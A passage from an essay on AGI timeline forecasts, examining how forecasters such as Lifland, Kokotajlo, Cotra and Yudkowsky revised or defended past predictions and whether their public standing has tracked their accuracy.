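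A long run of changes in one direction suggests that a forecaster is reacting too slowly. Lifland's AGI median was 2060 in 2021, then 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and finally 2031 in April 2025. After three or four such changes, he might have guessed the direction of the next one and made it early. He may also have been responding to a series of real surprises. In July 2022 he wrote that he had "badly underestimated" AI's progress on two tests. But he says he moved to 2035 partly because he had spent time around people who expected AGI sooner.

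The team's reaction to METR's report is easier to judge, because the team's August model had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up METR later estimated. If METR is right, a large revision was the correct response. But the surprise counts against the August forecast, which the team had just become more confident in.

Events that good forecasters give a 4% chance still happen one time in 25, so this could have been bad luck. But the speed-up of AI research is central to the team's model, and *AI 2027* had overestimated that speed-up in 2025. Being too high one year and too low the next suggests the team's ranges were too narrow, and a reader should probably widen them before moving the dates.

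Mowshowitz is stricter, arguing on thezvi that anyone who made a major update after METR's report must have made a mistake earlier. That follows only if the same evidence was already available, as he thinks it was. The size of the update isn't enough to show a mistake, as the forecaster at 20% illustrates. He also mentions that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of just 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so if the evidence was obvious, some of the people best placed to see it missed it.

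### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

A forecaster can also lose standing when somebody collects their old predictions. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel collected those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had recently written that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel advised readers to give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who had studied the subject for a long time. He was mainly concerned with estimates of danger, but two of his clearest examples are predictions that did not come true by the date Yudkowsky gave.

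In 1999, Yudkowsky, then about 20, guessed that molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) would arrive by 2010. He thought this technology would destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

Garfinkel also criticised Yudkowsky's side of a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky had imagined a small team with a few deep insights and little computing power building an AI that could rewrite itself and transform the world. Hanson gave more importance to computing power and data, which fits what happened better, though Garfinkel noted that Hanson had also praised a project to teach a computer common sense by hand, which now looks like a dead end. Garfinkel also complained that Yudkowsky had treated incomplete arguments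 as nearly decisive and had never publicly taken these mistakes into account.

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said a complete review would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He thought the selection was fair because Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often drew attention to his own successes. A selected list can refute the claim that Yudkowsky is exceptionally reliable, but it can't show that he is less reliable than other people, because nobody has searched their old writing in the same way.

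Some readers objected that the examples were old and compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly high school essay. In later reflections, Garfinkel answered that few people of that age decide a technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade, start an organisation and spend years on the problem. He also thought the old forecast was strikingly similar to Yudkowsky's current one. Both points are fair, but a forecast from 1999 is weaker evidence about Yudkowsky in his forties than a recent one would be.

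Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a more fundamental objection. He argued that people who open up a new subject have to make bold claims, and he considered a mixed record "the price of entry". Cautious people have cleaner records partly because they say less. They also tend to report views that already take account of other people's, so readers who favour them may be deferring to people who are themselves deferring. Ngo accepted that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but he wanted readers to correct for that and still give Yudkowsky's ideas a lot of weight.

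Ngo gave an example of how little the correction might matter. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of a claim that most researchers think is 10% likely. A reader halves his figure to 45% and gives it 30% of the weight. The reader's probability is then 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%, or 20.5%, about twice what it would be without Yudkowsky. Ngo thought a factor of two would rarely change a decision about which AI research to fund.

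Another researcher, Rohin Shah, replied that it is often much more than a factor of two. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing some other catastrophe helps in only one case in 10,000, compared with half of all cases if the chance is 50%.

Ngo's argument works better for choosing which ideas to study than for predicting a date. Someone deciding whether to start a five-year doctorate needs to know how likely AGI is within five years, and an original thinker may be no better at estimating that than anyone else. As Garfinkel pointed out, the first person to take a theory seriously is not necessarily the best judge of whether it's true, and may be too attached to it.

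Garfinkel conceded that he hadn't properly weighed Yudkowsky's failures against his years of thought, so his conclusion went further than his evidence. He also regretted not explaining how he had found the examples, which were the ones that came to mind after he had read a lot of old material. He still thought the examples showed a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions.

### "Nearly right" and "only the timing was off"

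When Philip Tetlock asked the experts in his long study of political forecasting to explain their failed forecasts, many said they had been nearly right. Experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to keep power, for instance, tended to believe the hardliners' coup of 1991 had almost succeeded. Others said that only the timing was off, that an unforeseeable shock had intervened, or that the conditions for their prediction had never been met. Some argued that they had made "the right mistake", because erring the other way would have been more dangerous.

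Experts' excuses for failed forecasts can be true, but Tetlock complained that experts used them selectively. The more confident experts had been, the more likely they were to make such excuses, and experts who had been right seldom asked whether they had nearly been wrong.

People who predicted early dates most often defend their forecasts by saying they were wrong only about timing. Hinton called his prediction about radiologists "way early", although he also explained what he had misunderstood about their work. The pace multiplier for *AI 2027* is a more careful version of this defence, because it turns every shortfall into a delay. In August, Kokotajlo reasoned that progress at 75% of the scenario's pace would bring an Automated Coder in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. Unlike the claim that "it's just taking longer", these dates can turn out to be wrong. But the method assumes that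 the scenario is wrong only about speed, and the multiplier wouldn't show a stall in AI progress until after it had happened.

Lifland and colleagues also came close to a "nearly right" defence in August. Their worst quantitative error was in forecasting how much the public would care about AI, and they wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. They may be right, although they had chosen the survey themselves. In the same review, they plainly admitted that China had not consolidated its AI projects as the scenario described.

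Forecasters who leave their probabilities unclear have other ways to defend a failed forecast. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected Anthropic's forecast to be clearly wrong by mid-2027. It also asked what probability the company had meant, because wording such as "we expect" suggests more than 50%, but some of the company's statements sounded less definite. If the date passes without AGI, Anthropic can point to those weaker statements. The *AI 2027* team has less need of this defence because it noted its later medians in a footnote at publication. Yet even Lifland was casual about what the dates meant, telling AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that one could debate whether they were "the median or the mode or whatever".

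People who expected slow progress also have ways to defend a failed forecast. One, which fits the views of Ege Erdil and Ramez Naam, is to say that AI did well on tests that don't measure what matters. This is a good defence for someone who predicted the high scores, but a poor one for someone who predicted low scores and lost interest in the test once AI did well.

Another defence of forecasts that were too slow is that heavy spending caused the unexpected progress. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), critics of the idea of runaway progress note that recent gains depended on huge investments that may not continue. This is a sensible warning about the future, but it doesn't excuse the earlier forecasts, because anyone predicting when AGI will arrive has to predict investment too.

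In his review of Cotra's report, which a reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading quoted, Scott Alexander praised the parts of her model that were close but said that she "got killed on algorithmic progress". He identified the assumption that Cotra's successors had to fix, rather than excusing the forecast as "nearly right".

### Do past failures matter?

In November 2026 Mowshowitz advised people revising their timelines that what mattered was what happens next, writing that "Past predictive failures are not what is important." He wanted them to prepare both for superintelligence arriving in 2027 and for it not arriving.

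He is right about the evidence itself. METR's estimate doesn't become less accurate because people who cite it used to expect slower progress, or because the *AI 2027* team used to expect faster progress. People also admit errors more readily if nobody punishes them for it, and a forecaster afraid of looking inconsistent may stick to a bad forecast.

But most readers can't assess METR's evidence, part of which Anthropic removed, and have to decide whose interpretation to trust. For them, a forecaster's past failures are some of the best information available, because they show whether the forecaster tends to be too early, too late or too sure. Mowshowitz himself uses such information when he criticises people for updating late. His advice also suits anyone with a poor record, whichever way they were wrong, so readers should be wary of it when it comes from a forecaster who is asking to be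 believed again.

### Has standing followed accuracy?

In these cases, authors' standing doesn't seem to have closely followed the accuracy of their forecasts. During 2025, Kokotajlo pushed his median AGI forecast back by more than two years as events fell behind his scenario, yet newspapers began calling him a leading expert. In November 2026, Mother Jones counted him among the "most alarmed and influential voices" in AI safety, along with Cotra, whose 2020 median forecast now looks decades too late to many forecasters.

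Kokotajlo and Cotra may still deserve their influence. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay was unusually accurate, and Cotra abandoned her old date long ago and later did very well in a forecasting survey. Readers may also trust them because they say publicly when they change their minds. It is unclear from the evidence whether their influence comes from these things or simply from fame.

Four months after Garfinkel's essay, Yudkowsky was still among the five sources that forum users named most often when asked whom they deferred to on timelines. The essay evidently didn't destroy his standing, but it may have lowered it. Nobody had run the survey before the essay, so there is no earlier result to compare.

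Moving a forecast's date back can even win over a sceptic. Isshiki (一色, 2026), who edits a Japanese technology site, first thought *AI 2027* was close to fortune-telling. After the team moved its dates back, he recommended its forecast as good material for a thought experiment, though not as settled fact. He believed the new model was more realistic about shortages of power and chips. Ten months later, the team was predicting a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

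All of this evidence is anecdotal. It consists of journalists' descriptions, one small survey and individual readers' reactions, and it leaves out forecasters whom nobody quoted again after a bad prediction. To find out whether audiences reward accuracy, researchers would have to ask the same people how much they trust several forecasters before and after some of the forecasts come due. Nobody seems to have done this for AI timelines.

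Mother Jones also reports that some people who used to doubt these warnings have partly changed their minds. The early forecasters have therefore gained standing from METR's estimate before any of their main predictions has come true. Their forecasts have also become easier to prove wrong. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland both had medians later than 2027, so an uneventful 2027 would not have contradicted either of them. Now Lifland and colleagues all say that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive by the end of that year. If it doesn't, and nobody has deliberately slowed AI down, they will have been wrong about something they called likely.
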